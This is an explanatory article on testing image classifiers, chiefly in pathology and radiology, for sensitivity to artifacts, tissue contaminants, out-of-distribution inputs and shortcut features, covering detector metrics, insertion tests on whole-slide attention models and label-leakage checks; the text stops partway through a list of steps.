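# How to test whether an automated system is fooled by artifacts and out-of-distribution inputs

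## What does it mean for an automated system to be fooled by an artifact?

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as biopsies with and without cancer or benign and malignant moles. In use, it also receives inputs that those examples did not prepare it for, such as a slide with a thread across it, a photograph with pen ink beside the mole, or the wrong file. An artifact is a feature that preparation, equipment or handling adds to an input and that carries no information about the correct category. Evaluators want to know whether artifacts and unfamiliar inputs change a classifier's answers, and whether anything in the system would stop bad answers from reaching users. Most of the detailed work comes from medical imaging, where the artifacts are well documented.

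Suppose a laboratory gives a program a slide of placenta to find out whether its small arteries show a disease linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy, and a scrap of prostate is in one corner of the slide. The scrap is a contaminant, meaning foreign material in an otherwise valid input. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models in real world* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023), a study that added foreign tissue to slides on purpose, describes how contamination happens in ordinary practice. A badly cleaned tool can carry a bit of one specimen into the next, or specimens from several patients can share a processing tank. A fragment can also drift loose in a water bath and settle on someone else's slide, which is why pathologists call it a "floater".

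A pathologist who sees prostate tissue on a slide where it doesn't belong knows it got there by mistake and ignores it. Pathology residents in the United States learn to recognize normal tissue at the first of five levels of competence, and floaters (stray tissue from another specimen) at the second. The program was trained to make only one distinction in one type of specimen, so it will return "diseased" or "healthy" for any image it receives.

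### Why a classifier always answers

The last step of the calculation is to blame. A typical classifier computes one raw score for each class it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For class $i$ with score $s_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. Suppose the slide gets a score of 4 for "diseased" and 1 for "healthy". Then $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ is about 2.7, for a total of 57.3. Dividing 54.6 by 57.3 gives 0.95, so the program reports disease with 95% confidence. The calculation uses only the scores, so an image of a placenta, a piece of prostate or a parking lot would also get 95% if it produced the scores 4 and 1.

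Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. With two classes, only the gap between the scores affects the confidence. Subtracting 5 from scores of 4 and 1 gives −1 and −4, which one might read as weak support for either class, but the gap is still 3 and the confidence is still 95%. Widening the gap to 4 raises the confidence to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to softmax's use of the fast-growing exponential function, because a small addition to a score can change the probabilities substantially. Equal scores give each class 50%, which means that the scores don't favor either class, not that both classes are wrong.

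So the system cannot answer "none of these." *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on recognizing radio signals, points out that dividing by the total makes sense only if the listed classes cover every possibility. Researchers call this the closed-world assumption, and it fails as soon as a deployed system receives an input that belongs to none of those classes.

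The obvious fixes are incomplete. Bendale and Boult (2015) argue in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that adding an "other" class covers only the kinds of unknown object somebody thought to collect, and nobody can collect them all. Refusing low-confidence answers rejects uncertain inputs, but unknown inputs need not be uncertain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs and then shown an airplane. If the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence.

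A third repair replaces softmax with the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which converts each class's score separately, so the results need not add up to one. The scores −1 and −4 then become 27% and 2%, low enough to suggest that neither class fits, but the scores 4 and 1 become 98% and 73%. The sigmoid therefore helps only when foreign images produce low raw scores, and training on the known classes alone does not guarantee this.

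### Kinds of foreign input

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is of a kind the training data contained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or is of a different kind. OOD inputs are a very broad category, which researchers divide into narrower ones. For one example in *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection of medical test sets, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one common type of MRI brain scan to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. A new scan of that type, from the same machines, is ID.

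The training data excluded all scans from one model of scanner. Those scans are an example of covariate shift because the input looks different but one of the known answers is still correct: the person either has Alzheimer's or does not. A scan of a brain damaged by stroke is an example of semantic shift because the patient belongs to neither of the two groups, so every available answer is wrong. It is also near-OOD, meaning that it is out-of-distribution but closely resembles the training data, since it is the same type of scan of the same organ. An MRI scan of a heart is far-OOD because it is obviously different from the training data.

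Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, put the distinction in symbols. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$, stays the same. Semantic shift introduces labels that were not in the training set. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. This seems the clearest view because an input can shift along both, as a stroke patient's scan from an unfamiliar machine does.

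Papers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution images, defines near-OOD as a shift in meaning only and far-OOD as a shift in both meaning and appearance. Gutbrod and colleagues classify CT scans as near-OOD even though the scans show people from the same study and the diagnoses still apply. They do so because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, and a classifier trained on MRI shouldn't be expected to handle it. A reader comparing two benchmarks has to check what each one counts as near-OOD.

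Researchers also disagree over whether covariate shift counts as out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* treats such inputs as in-distribution because a good classifier should handle a change of lighting or style. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that detecting semantic shift is the mainstream task, but allow that a high-risk system, such as a medical one, may do better to refuse any input that deviates from its training data. The wider definition, which includes covariate shift, is more useful for artifacts. Ink on the skin doesn't change whether a mole is benign, so under the narrow definition an inked photograph would never count as out-of-distribution, and a detector that ignored the ink would have made no error.

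Most of the artifacts are mundane. *GrandQC*, a quality-control tool for pathology slides, deals with tissue folds, threads, air bubbles, fingerprints, pen marks and out-of-focus areas. *DermArtifactDB*, a labeled set of skin images, includes rulers, ink, colored patches and bubbles in the gel that doctors put on the skin. A contaminant, such as a scrap of another patient's tumor, is harder to recognize than these because it is real diseased tissue, and the only problem is that it came from the wrong patient.

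A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that a system has learned to use because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it has no real connection with the task. The review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* gives the example of a melanoma classifier whose predictions were associated with surgical skin markings. If doctors mostly mark the moles that worry them, ink will be correlated with melanoma in the training photographs, and a classifier can score well by looking for ink. An inked photograph is ordinary input for this classifier, but it would be OOD for one trained only on unmarked photographs. Whether an artifact is OOD depends on the training data, so nobody can tell from the image alone.

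### Three questions that people confuse

An evaluator has three separate questions to answer about an input: whether it is foreign, whether the foreign part changed the system's answer, and whether the system rejected it. People tend to conflate these by assuming that a foreign input must produce a wrong answer and that a good system must therefore reject it. To answer the first question, the evaluator checks where the input came from and what the training data contained. To answer the second, the evaluator compares the system's outputs on a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of the input that differ only in whether the contaminant or artifact is present. To answer the third, the evaluator checks what the system, or a separate detector attached to it, did with the input.

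The invented cases below show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Foreign? | Answer changed? | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta slide with a scrap of prostate; the program still reports "healthy", correctly | Yes | No | No |
| The same slide, but the scrap turns "healthy" into "diseased" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same slide; the scrap has no effect, but a detector flags it | Yes | No | Yes |
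| Inked mole, where the training data was full of inked moles; the ink turns "benign" into "malignant" | No | Yes | No |
| Clean, ordinary placenta slide that a detector flags anyway | No | No | Yes |

The inked mole is the case people most often miss. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag it, because ink appeared in the training data, where the classifier learned to rely on it.

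"Changed" also needs a definition before the test starts. A contaminant may flip the label, or it may only lower the confidence, say from 95% to 60%. Both are effects, but only a flipped label is an error. A wholly foreign input, such as the heart scan given to the brain classifier, has no clean version to compare against and no right answer, so the only good outcome is rejection. Here, a system is fooled when an artifact moves it to an answer the real evidence does not support, or when it answers a question that has no right answer among its options, and in either case nothing stops the result.

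"Foreign" has a less definite boundary than the table suggests. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph brightened step by step. Eventually it stops resembling the training data, but there is no obvious step at which this happens. Anthony and colleagues make the related point that fixing an exact boundary in advance would presuppose a perfect detector. In practice, each evaluator chooses the boundary and should state it.

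Guérin and colleagues prefer not to depend on that line. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argue that a safety monitor should reject everything outside that scope, whether or not it is foreign. This is called failure detection. A detector of foreign inputs may instead reject a slightly overexposed photograph that the model would label correctly, and accept a typical photograph that the model labels wrongly. The first kind of mismatch disappears only under semantic shift, because the classifier cannot be right there.

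Their argument is convincing about the final purpose, since a hospital cares about wrong diagnoses, not distributions. The narrower question is still useful, because an evaluator who wants to know why a system failed, or whether it will fail again with next month's slides, has to know whether the input was foreign. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps both questions by giving each input two scores, one for whether it is familiar and one for whether the label can be trusted. Each score has its own threshold, and the system accepts an answer only if the input passes both.

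### Two numbers for grading a detector

An OOD detector scores each input and rejects those beyond a threshold. In what follows, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the detector rejects inputs with low scores. A stricter threshold rejects more foreign inputs, but also more valid ones.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice. It is the chance that a randomly drawn valid input scores higher than a randomly drawn foreign one, with ties counting half. Say three valid inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and two foreign ones score 6 and 2. The valid input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is five sixths, or 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

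FPR95 does fix a threshold. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes it as an accept-or-reject rule. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of valid inputs, and FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs that it also accepts. With 1,000 valid slides, the threshold is set so that 950 pass. If 120 out of 200 foreign slides also pass, FPR95 is 60%. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where the "positive" inputs are the valid ones.

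Some papers reverse this definition. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another but use FPR95 in two opposite senses, without explaining which. In the reversed sense, the foreign inputs are the positives. The threshold is set where the detector catches 95% of them, here 190 of the 200, and FPR95 is the share of valid inputs wrongly rejected at that threshold. If the detector rejects 300 of the 1,000 valid slides, the reversed FPR95 is 30%, compared with 60% under the first definition for the same detector and slides.

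One reason to report AUROC is that it does not change when the two classes swap roles, provided the scores change sign too. But it can make a detector look better than it is in use. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of valid inputs accepted against the share of foreign inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The detector above accepts 70% of valid slides when it accepts 5% of foreign ones, and 95% of valid slides when it accepts 60% of foreign ones. Straight lines from the bottom-left corner of the graph through those two points to the top-right corner give an area of about 86%. That looks respectable, but a laboratory willing to lose only one valid slide in twenty would accept most of the foreign ones.

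## What happens when foreign material is added to an input the system reads correctly?

An insertion test checks whether a known contaminant or artifact changes a system's answers. The evaluator adds a measured amount of it to inputs that the system handles well, runs the system again and compares the answers. Each input and its contaminated copy form a counterfactual pair, so any change in the answer is due to the added material.

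The evaluator then repeats the test at several doses and plots the error against the dose. This dose-response curve shows how the error grows, which a single result can't. A system may be unaffected by small amounts and then fail abruptly, or it may go wrong at the smallest dose and get little worse after that. The correct answer has to stay the same at every dose. This is easy to guarantee for a scrap of prostate on a placenta slide, because the scrap has no bearing on the placenta's arteries, but harder for blur, because a badly blurred image no longer shows the disease.

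### Nine contaminants and four models

Irmakci and colleagues at Northwestern University ran this test on four whole-slide models, which take an entire digitized slide and return one answer. Three analyze placenta slides. One detects decidual arteriopathy, an artery disease linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy, one estimates gestational age (how far the pregnancy had advanced), and one classifies slides as having one of three kinds of lesion or none. The fourth model detects cancer in prostate needle biopsies.

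The contaminants came from nine slides, each of a different tissue: bladder (a low-grade tumor), blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. A whole-slide model divides each slide into small squares called patches. To contaminate a patient's slide, the researchers drew random patches from one of the nine slides and added them to the patient's own. A 10% dose means ten foreign patches for every hundred of the patient's, and a 100% dose means equal numbers of each. The researchers kept all of the patient's patches unchanged, so the input still contained all the evidence for the correct answer.

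The table shows the most harmful contaminant for each model. Some counts are fractions because they average several random draws.

| Model and measure | No contaminant | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidual arteriopathy: balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.69 at 1% prostate | close to 0.5 at 10% prostate |
| Gestational age: average error | 1.66 weeks | 2.37 weeks at 5% bladder | 6.87 weeks at 30% bladder |
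| Placental lesions: slides wrongly labeled as clots | 4 | 26.5 at 20% blood | 64.2 at 70% blood |
| Prostate cancer: false positives among 314 cancer-free samples | 20 | 51 at 10% bladder | 197 at 100% bladder |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased slides that the model catches and the share of healthy slides that it clears. The arteriopathy model caught 60% and cleared 88%, which gives 0.74. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, so one prostate patch per hundred reduced this model's margin over guessing by about a fifth. Small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder made healthy slides look diseased, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate made the model miss disease. A laboratory therefore couldn't compensate by making the model stricter or more lenient for every slide.

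The reported errors in estimating gestational age are inconsistent. In the results section of their preprint, Irmakci and colleagues report an average error of 2.37 weeks at 5% bladder and 3.36 weeks at 10%. Their abstract gives 2.371 weeks at 10%, as does the abstract of the version that Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues published in *Modern Pathology* in 2024. The dose that adds about five days of error is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, but bladder makes the estimates worse in either case.

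Correlation can stay high even when estimates are far off. At 30% bladder, the same model's average error was almost seven weeks, but R², used here to measure the correlation between estimated and true ages, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 because bladder had lowered every estimate by a similar amount. For example, if a model estimated placentas of 30, 35 and 40 weeks as 23, 28 and 33 weeks, the correlation would be perfect although each estimate was seven weeks too low.

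The blood result has a discrepancy too. Both abstracts report false-negative diagnoses of intervillous thrombi, which are clots in the spaces of the placenta. The detailed results instead describe false positives, in which the model labeled normal slides, and some with another lesion, as clots. The detailed results are more credible because they include counts at each dose and a plausible cause. Pathologists distinguish a true clot from loose blood by a pattern called the lines of Zahn, and the model evidently didn't. The blood experiment is also the most realistic one, because loose blood often arrives with a placenta and can easily make up a third of the tissue on the slide, which is a 50% dose. Yet at 20% blood, balanced accuracy had only moved from 0.894 to 0.891, so an evaluator who plotted that measure alone would have seen an almost flat curve.

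### Why one patch can outweigh a hundred

A small fragment can have this much influence because of how the models combine patches. All four use attention pooling, a method that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling proposed in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). It works as follows:

1. The program cuts the slide into patches and discards the empty ones.
2. A fixed network converts each patch $k$ into a list of numbers $h_k$ that describes its appearance.
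3. A small attention network gives each patch a score $s_k$.
4. Softmax turns the scores into weights $a_k$ that add up to one, as it does with a classifier's class scores.
5. The program averages the patches with those weights, $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$, and the final layers turn $z$ into an answer.

*Multi-instance Learning as Downstream Task of Self-Supervised Learning-based Pre-trained Model* (2025) spells out the usual form of the score:

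$$s_k = w^{\top}\left(\tanh(V h_k) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_k)\right)$$

The tanh part produces values between −1 and 1. The sigmoid part produces values between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two entry by entry ($\odot$) lets the sigmoid part act as a gate that can shut off any tanh value. Training sets $V$, $U$ and $w$.

Now take a slide with 100 patient patches, each with an attention score of 0, and add one contaminant patch with a score of 4. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the total is 154.6. The contaminant gets 54.6 of that, or 35% of the weight, and the patient's hundred patches share the other 65%. Suppose that each patient patch votes −1, for "healthy", and the contaminant votes +3, for "diseased". Without the contaminant the total is −1. With it, the total is

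$$0.647 \times (-1) + 0.353 \times 3 = +0.41$$

and the answer flips, although every one of the patient's patches still votes "healthy". (Adding up votes is exact only when the last step is a simple weighted sum. The Northwestern models have further layers there, but the averaging works the same way.)

With a plain average instead of attention, the contaminant would get 1/101 of the weight and the total would be −0.96. It would take 34 such patches to flip the answer. With attention, the same contaminant has less effect on a larger slide. Among 1,000 patient patches, it gets only 5% of the weight and the total stays at −0.79. This is one reason to worry more about a stray fragment in a thin needle biopsy than in a broad section of placenta.

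A contaminant causes errors only if the model gives it a large attention weight and it shifts the prediction toward a wrong answer. In the gestational-age model, umbilical cord was among the tissues that received the most attention, particularly at low doses, but it did not significantly increase error. In the same model, the average prostate patch received twice the attention of the average placenta patch. Irmakci and colleagues regard any substantial attention to foreign tissue as a failure, even when the answer is right, because it means the model has not learned that these diseases belong to particular tissues. They are right that the model has not learned this, but it is hard to see how training could have taught it. If the training slides contain little or no bladder, high attention scores for bladder cause no training errors, so training does not lower them.

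The study's corresponding author, Jeffery Goldstein, calls the competition for attention "zero sum" in Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, 'mistakes can happen'*. The attention weights must add up to one, so any weight given to the contaminant is taken from the patient's tissue. They add up to one even on a slide where no patch deserves much weight.

Empty background can also take most of a model's attention. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examined an attention model that looks for cancer in lymph nodes. On one slide with a mark left by the scanner, patches that were mostly empty background made up 19.5% of the input and received 94.9% of the attention. When the researchers removed these patches, the average predicted probability of tumor fell from 96% to 15%, and all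 three trained copies of the model changed their answer. The slide did contain a tumor, so the removal made a correct answer wrong. An evaluator who only counted correct answers on the unaltered slides would have had no reason to examine this one. It was the most extreme of 27 slides with scanner marks, and removing such patches changed any copy's answer on only four.

Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues (2026) found in *ASMIL* that attention in such models is over-concentrated and fluctuates from one round of training to the next. To spread attention more evenly and stabilize it, they train with a second "anchor" model that uses a normalized sigmoid instead of softmax. They report better diagnostic scores on existing models.

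In the worked example, a normalized sigmoid would give each patient patch 0.5 before division and the contaminant 0.98, so the contaminant's share would drop from 35% to about 2%. This drop depends on the raw scores. If the patient's patches scored −4 instead of 0, each would get only 0.018, and the contaminant's share would be 35% again. The change could help against contaminants, but an insertion test would have to confirm it.

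### Random doses and a chosen worst case

All the doses in the table are random draws, so they show the effect of typical patches from one contaminant slide. Irmakci and colleagues also selected the ten bladder patches to which the prostate model gave the most attention and added them to every prostate sample. The model then classified 306 of 316 cancer-free samples as cancerous, a false-positive rate of 97%, compared with 6% without contaminants. Random bladder patches raised the rate to 16% at a 10% dose, and only to 63% when there was as much bladder as prostate.

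The harm therefore depends heavily on which patches get in, and the amount of foreign tissue predicts it poorly. The researchers give the area of the ten patches as 0.033 square millimeters, though the patch size and magnification in their methods imply about 0.14. Both figures are far below the 1 square millimeter that an average real contaminant covers. The ten patches show low-grade bladder tumor that would look ordinary to a pathologist.

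The 97% roughly indicates how bad things can get with one bladder slide and one way of choosing patches. It doesn't estimate how often a real bladder fragment would cause a false alarm, because real fragments don't end up on slides because the model scores them highly. Irmakci and colleagues contrast their method with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to force an error, and point out that theirs needs no access to the model. That is true of the random doses, but choosing the ten patches required the model's attention scores, which makes this experiment a mild form of deliberate search for worst cases.

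The error bars on the random results reflect only variation between patches from a single slide. At a 10% dose, the count of false positives was 51 plus or minus 2.7 over ten repetitions, each of which drew different patches from the same bladder slide. A high-grade bladder tumor, or another slide of the same low-grade kind, could give quite different numbers. Irmakci and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one slide per tissue, and argue that this uncertainty proves their point about unpredictable models. The uncertainty does support that general warning, but ranking bladder as more dangerous than colon would require several slides of each.

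### Damaging the image instead of adding to it

Before the Northwestern study, most tests of this kind degraded the image itself. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) tested a prostate cancer model with more than 98% accuracy on six sets of 120,000 patches from four institutions. They kept only patches that the model classified correctly and applied twelve kinds of disturbance to each, most of them at several severities. Some disturbances changed the whole patch, such as blur, compression, stretching, brightness, contrast and staining. For others, the researchers cut dark spots, threads, fingerprint oil and stray squamous cells out of routine slides and laid them over the tissue. Squamous cells are flat surface cells that often contaminate prostate biopsies.

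They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of tumor calls that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of tumors found (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score started at 1.0 for every set. Threads lowered it to 0.92, and stretching lowered it to between 0.96 and 0.98. A single cluster of squamous cells lowered it slightly, and more clusters lowered it further.

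With JPEG compression, F1 stayed above 0.95 until the quality setting reached 15%, then dropped suddenly. Blur, by contrast, caused errors even at the lightest level, where the model missed 372 of 50,000 tumor patches. At the next level it missed 2,476, or 5%, although both levels still look acceptable to pathologists. Missed tumors are worse than false alarms because a pathologist will normally review whatever the model flags but may never look at what it doesn't flag.

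Starting from a perfect score makes the results easy to read, but it also inflates the losses. No answer can improve, and patches that the model barely got right will flip under almost any disturbance. The test includes a check on this, because turning or mirroring a patch adds no artifact and destroys no information. Those changes alone lowered F1 by up to about 0.02. Fingerprint oil lowered it by a similar amount, so its effect is hard to distinguish from general fragility. Threads lowered F1 by 0.08, far more than turning or mirroring did.

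The model held up better on patches from its own training data than on the other five sets under every artifact, so a stress test on training images will overstate its robustness. One set was unusually sensitive to added brightness and contrast, and its scanner's operator had adjusted those settings by eye instead of using the manufacturer's calibration. The same change can have a larger effect on images that already deviate from the usual settings.

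A patch classifier also limits what a contaminant can do. A thread over one patch can spoil the prediction for that patch only, whereas in a whole-slide model with attention pooling, one patch can change the patient's diagnosis. The two designs therefore test different things. When a heavily blurred tumor patch is classified as benign, the error is partly due to the image, because some of the evidence is gone. Appending bladder tissue to a benign biopsy removes no evidence, so if the model then diagnoses cancer, the error is entirely the model's.

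### Newer pathology models

The Northwestern models took their patch descriptions from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Many current systems instead build on pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. These might well separate bladder from placenta more cleanly. It is less clear whether that would protect the final answer, because an attention network trained only on placentas would still set the weight given to the bladder tissue.

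Repeat tests on foundation models have mostly followed the older design of degrading the image. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve foundation models and several ResNets, an older type of image network, on eleven realistic disturbances at rising severity. The foundation models were consistently more robust. Size helped only up to a point, and mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumors, varied the staining and scanning of the slides themselves instead of editing the images digitally. Foundation models were again fairly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

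Parreño Centeno and colleagues came closer to an insertion test. Their model, built on the foundation model CONCH v1.5, outlines tumor and the supporting tissue around it. They cut real artifacts out of other slides and pasted them over 5%, 15% or 30% of each test image. They scored the outlines with the Dice measure, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect score is 1. At 30% coverage, the average score fell from 0.914 to 0.836. A version trained on images with pasted artifacts fell only to 0.896 and scored no worse on the original images. Training with random erasures of the same shapes helped much less, which suggests that the model had learned something about how artifacts look, not only how to cope with gaps.

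The training and test artifacts came from different slides but from the same broad mix of defects, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of artifact that was absent from training. Some of the loss may have been unavoidable, because the pasted artifacts hid tissue that the model still had to label. An evaluator could estimate that part by measuring the loss when plain gray shapes of the same size are pasted over the test images, then subtract it from the total.

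A flat dose-response curve can also come from a system that hardly uses the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) describes models that answer multiple-choice questions about tissue images. Several kept most of their accuracy as blur increased, and several also did well with the image missing or replaced with another. Before treating a flat curve as evidence of robustness, an evaluator should check that the system fails when the relevant tissue is removed from the image.

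### Appended patches and real contaminated slides

Appending patches imitates contamination fairly closely. Basic attention pooling does not use a patch's location on the slide, so an appended patch has exactly the same effect as one in a far corner. For a model that does use location, the tester would have to choose where to place the fragment.

The choice of patches is less realistic. A real floater is one connected piece, and neighboring patches tend to look alike. Random patches from across a contaminant slide average out its variety, so real fragments probably differ more in their effects than the random doses suggest. Many would be harmless, and a few might have nearly as much effect as the chosen ten. Real contaminants can also touch or overlap the patient's tissue, which produces patches that contain both. Appending patches never creates these mixed patches, but the squamous cells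 in the 2021 stress test did.

A patch added from another slide keeps that slide's color, so a model may react to the color instead of the tissue. A floater that lands on a slide before staining, by contrast, goes through the same stain and scanner as the tissue around it. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues found that patches grouped together by scanner even after color correction. Irmakci and colleagues scanned contaminants and patient slides on the same scanner, which leaves only differences in staining and preparation. A good control would append patches of the correct tissue from another patient. If that patient's healthy placenta shifts the answer as much as bladder does, the shift does not depend on the type of tissue.

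The contaminants should also be ones that a laboratory would encounter. Older prostate biopsies mostly went through the rectum, so the needle could pick up bits of bowel, while newer ones go through the skin. Colon tissue caused smaller errors than bladder tissue in the prostate model, but the colon result is probably more relevant to those older biopsies.

An evaluator can contaminate tissue physically. In *Tissue Contamination during Transportation of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Blocks*, Carll, Fuja and colleagues put containers of crumbly donor tissue together with containers of spongy recipient tissue and sent them through a hospital's pneumatic tube. They were studying how tissue spreads in transit, but an evaluator could use the same method to make slides with real contaminants from a known source. The evaluator would not have a clean copy of the same slide for comparison.

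Real accidents have the same drawback, and few have been published. Irmakci and colleagues cite two. In one, a floater on one of 80 slides led a model to report metastatic breast cancer. In the other, a pancreatic cancer model's only false positive among 34 slides came from stomach tissue that the biopsy had picked up on its way. These cases confirm that real contaminants cause errors, but they are far too few to plot a dose-response curve.

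If a pathologist has marked the contaminant on a real slide, the evaluator can reverse the insertion test by deleting the marked patches and running the model again. This gives a counterfactual pair with real contaminant. The deletion has to be precise. Parreño Centeno and colleagues removed every mostly empty patch, so they could not tell whether the scanner marks or something else in those patches had affected the model's answer. Deleting the same number of random patches of the patient's own tissue would show how much the answer changes just because the model has fewer patches.

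## Could the system have learned the artifact instead of the task?

Insertion tests start with inputs that a system answers correctly, but a correct answer may depend on an artifact. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of moles, half of them malignant, and doctors inked the skin beside 90% of the malignant moles and 10% of the benign ones. A model that classifies a mole as malignant if there is ink beside it, and benign otherwise, gets 900 right. The table shows how this model performs when the ink is distributed differently.

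| Test set | Malignant, ink | Malignant, no ink | Benign, ink | Benign, no ink | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 (90%) |
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 (50%) |
| Reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 100 (10%) |

Developers usually test a model on images they set aside at random from their own collection. Those images have the same pattern of ink as the training images, so this model would still score 90%. An evaluator can check for the problem without inspecting the model's internals, by examining the data or by changing which images count toward the score.

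### Cases from one source, healthy patients from another

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported programs that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. In such data, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, such as the style of the letters that mark the patient's left and right or the way the patient stood.

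They rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positives were 408 X-rays that a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. They trained a standard network on this dataset, then tested it on held-out images from the same sources and on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. The network did well on the held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

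Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on test data from that dataset and badly on the other one. The Spanish dataset was meant to be the cleaner of the two, since one research team had published all of it and all the patients came from one region. But its negatives came from one hospital, and its positives came from several hospitals in a different period, which evidently left enough differences between the two groups for the networks to learn.

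A drop in performance can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, showed the same gap. The task itself might also have changed. Journals print striking X-rays, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Heat maps and edited X-rays then suggested that the models relied on the side markers and the patients' positioning.

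Some of the performance that remained in Spain probably came from artifacts too. In both datasets, networks could recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or from the back. Radiographers often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand, so beam direction can predict serious illness at almost any hospital. A model that uses it can pass a test at a new hospital without having learned what COVID-19 looks like. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. That is plausible, but they showed only that cues such as beam direction were available in both datasets, and didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from them.

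### Predicting the label from the artifact alone

If a system could use an artifact as a shortcut, a program given only the artifact should be able to predict the label. Developers can test this before they train the system itself.

Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran the simplest version of this test in *Label leakage through file headers*. They gave a small classifier only the width, height, pixel count and aspect ratio of each mammogram. They decided in advance to stop and investigate any dataset on which the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a public archive from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, the average was 0.979. No normal mammogram in the archive had the same dimensions as any suspicious one, probably because someone had exported the two groups separately.

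Four crude statistics of sharpness and contrast still predicted the class at 0.85 after every image was resized to the same dimensions. A network that never receives the original dimensions could therefore still learn how the file was made.

In CMMD, a Chinese collection, the shortcut was which of its two parts a patient belonged to. One part is 51% malignant and the other 98%. Calling everything in the second part malignant and everything in the first benign correctly labels 753 of 1,316 malignant breasts (57%) and 544 of 556 benign ones (98%). For a yes-or-no feature like this, AUROC is the average of those two shares, 0.775.

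The patient's age alone scored 0.68 on the same collection. Toufah and colleagues report age but never stop a study because of it, since older women really do have more breast cancer. The age score is still useful, because a model's score of 0.68 on CMMD is no evidence that it uses the image.

Contrast and sharpness are harder to isolate than file dimensions. They vary with the X-ray machine and its software, but disease also appears on an X-ray as a change in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, therefore built networks that can recognize only the artifact, and tested them before relying on them:

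1. Take 46,894 chest X-rays with no disease and split them at random into two halves.
2. Change the contrast of one half and train a network, the "detective", to tell the halves apart. No image shows disease, so the network has only contrast to learn from. Train another detective on sharpness in the same way.
3. Run each detective on COVID-19 X-rays that should contain no such shortcut, because the positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months. It should score near 0.5.
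4. Alter the contrast or sharpness of only the positives in that set, or only the negatives. The matching detective should now score near 1 or near 0.
5. Run the detectives that pass on the dataset under suspicion.

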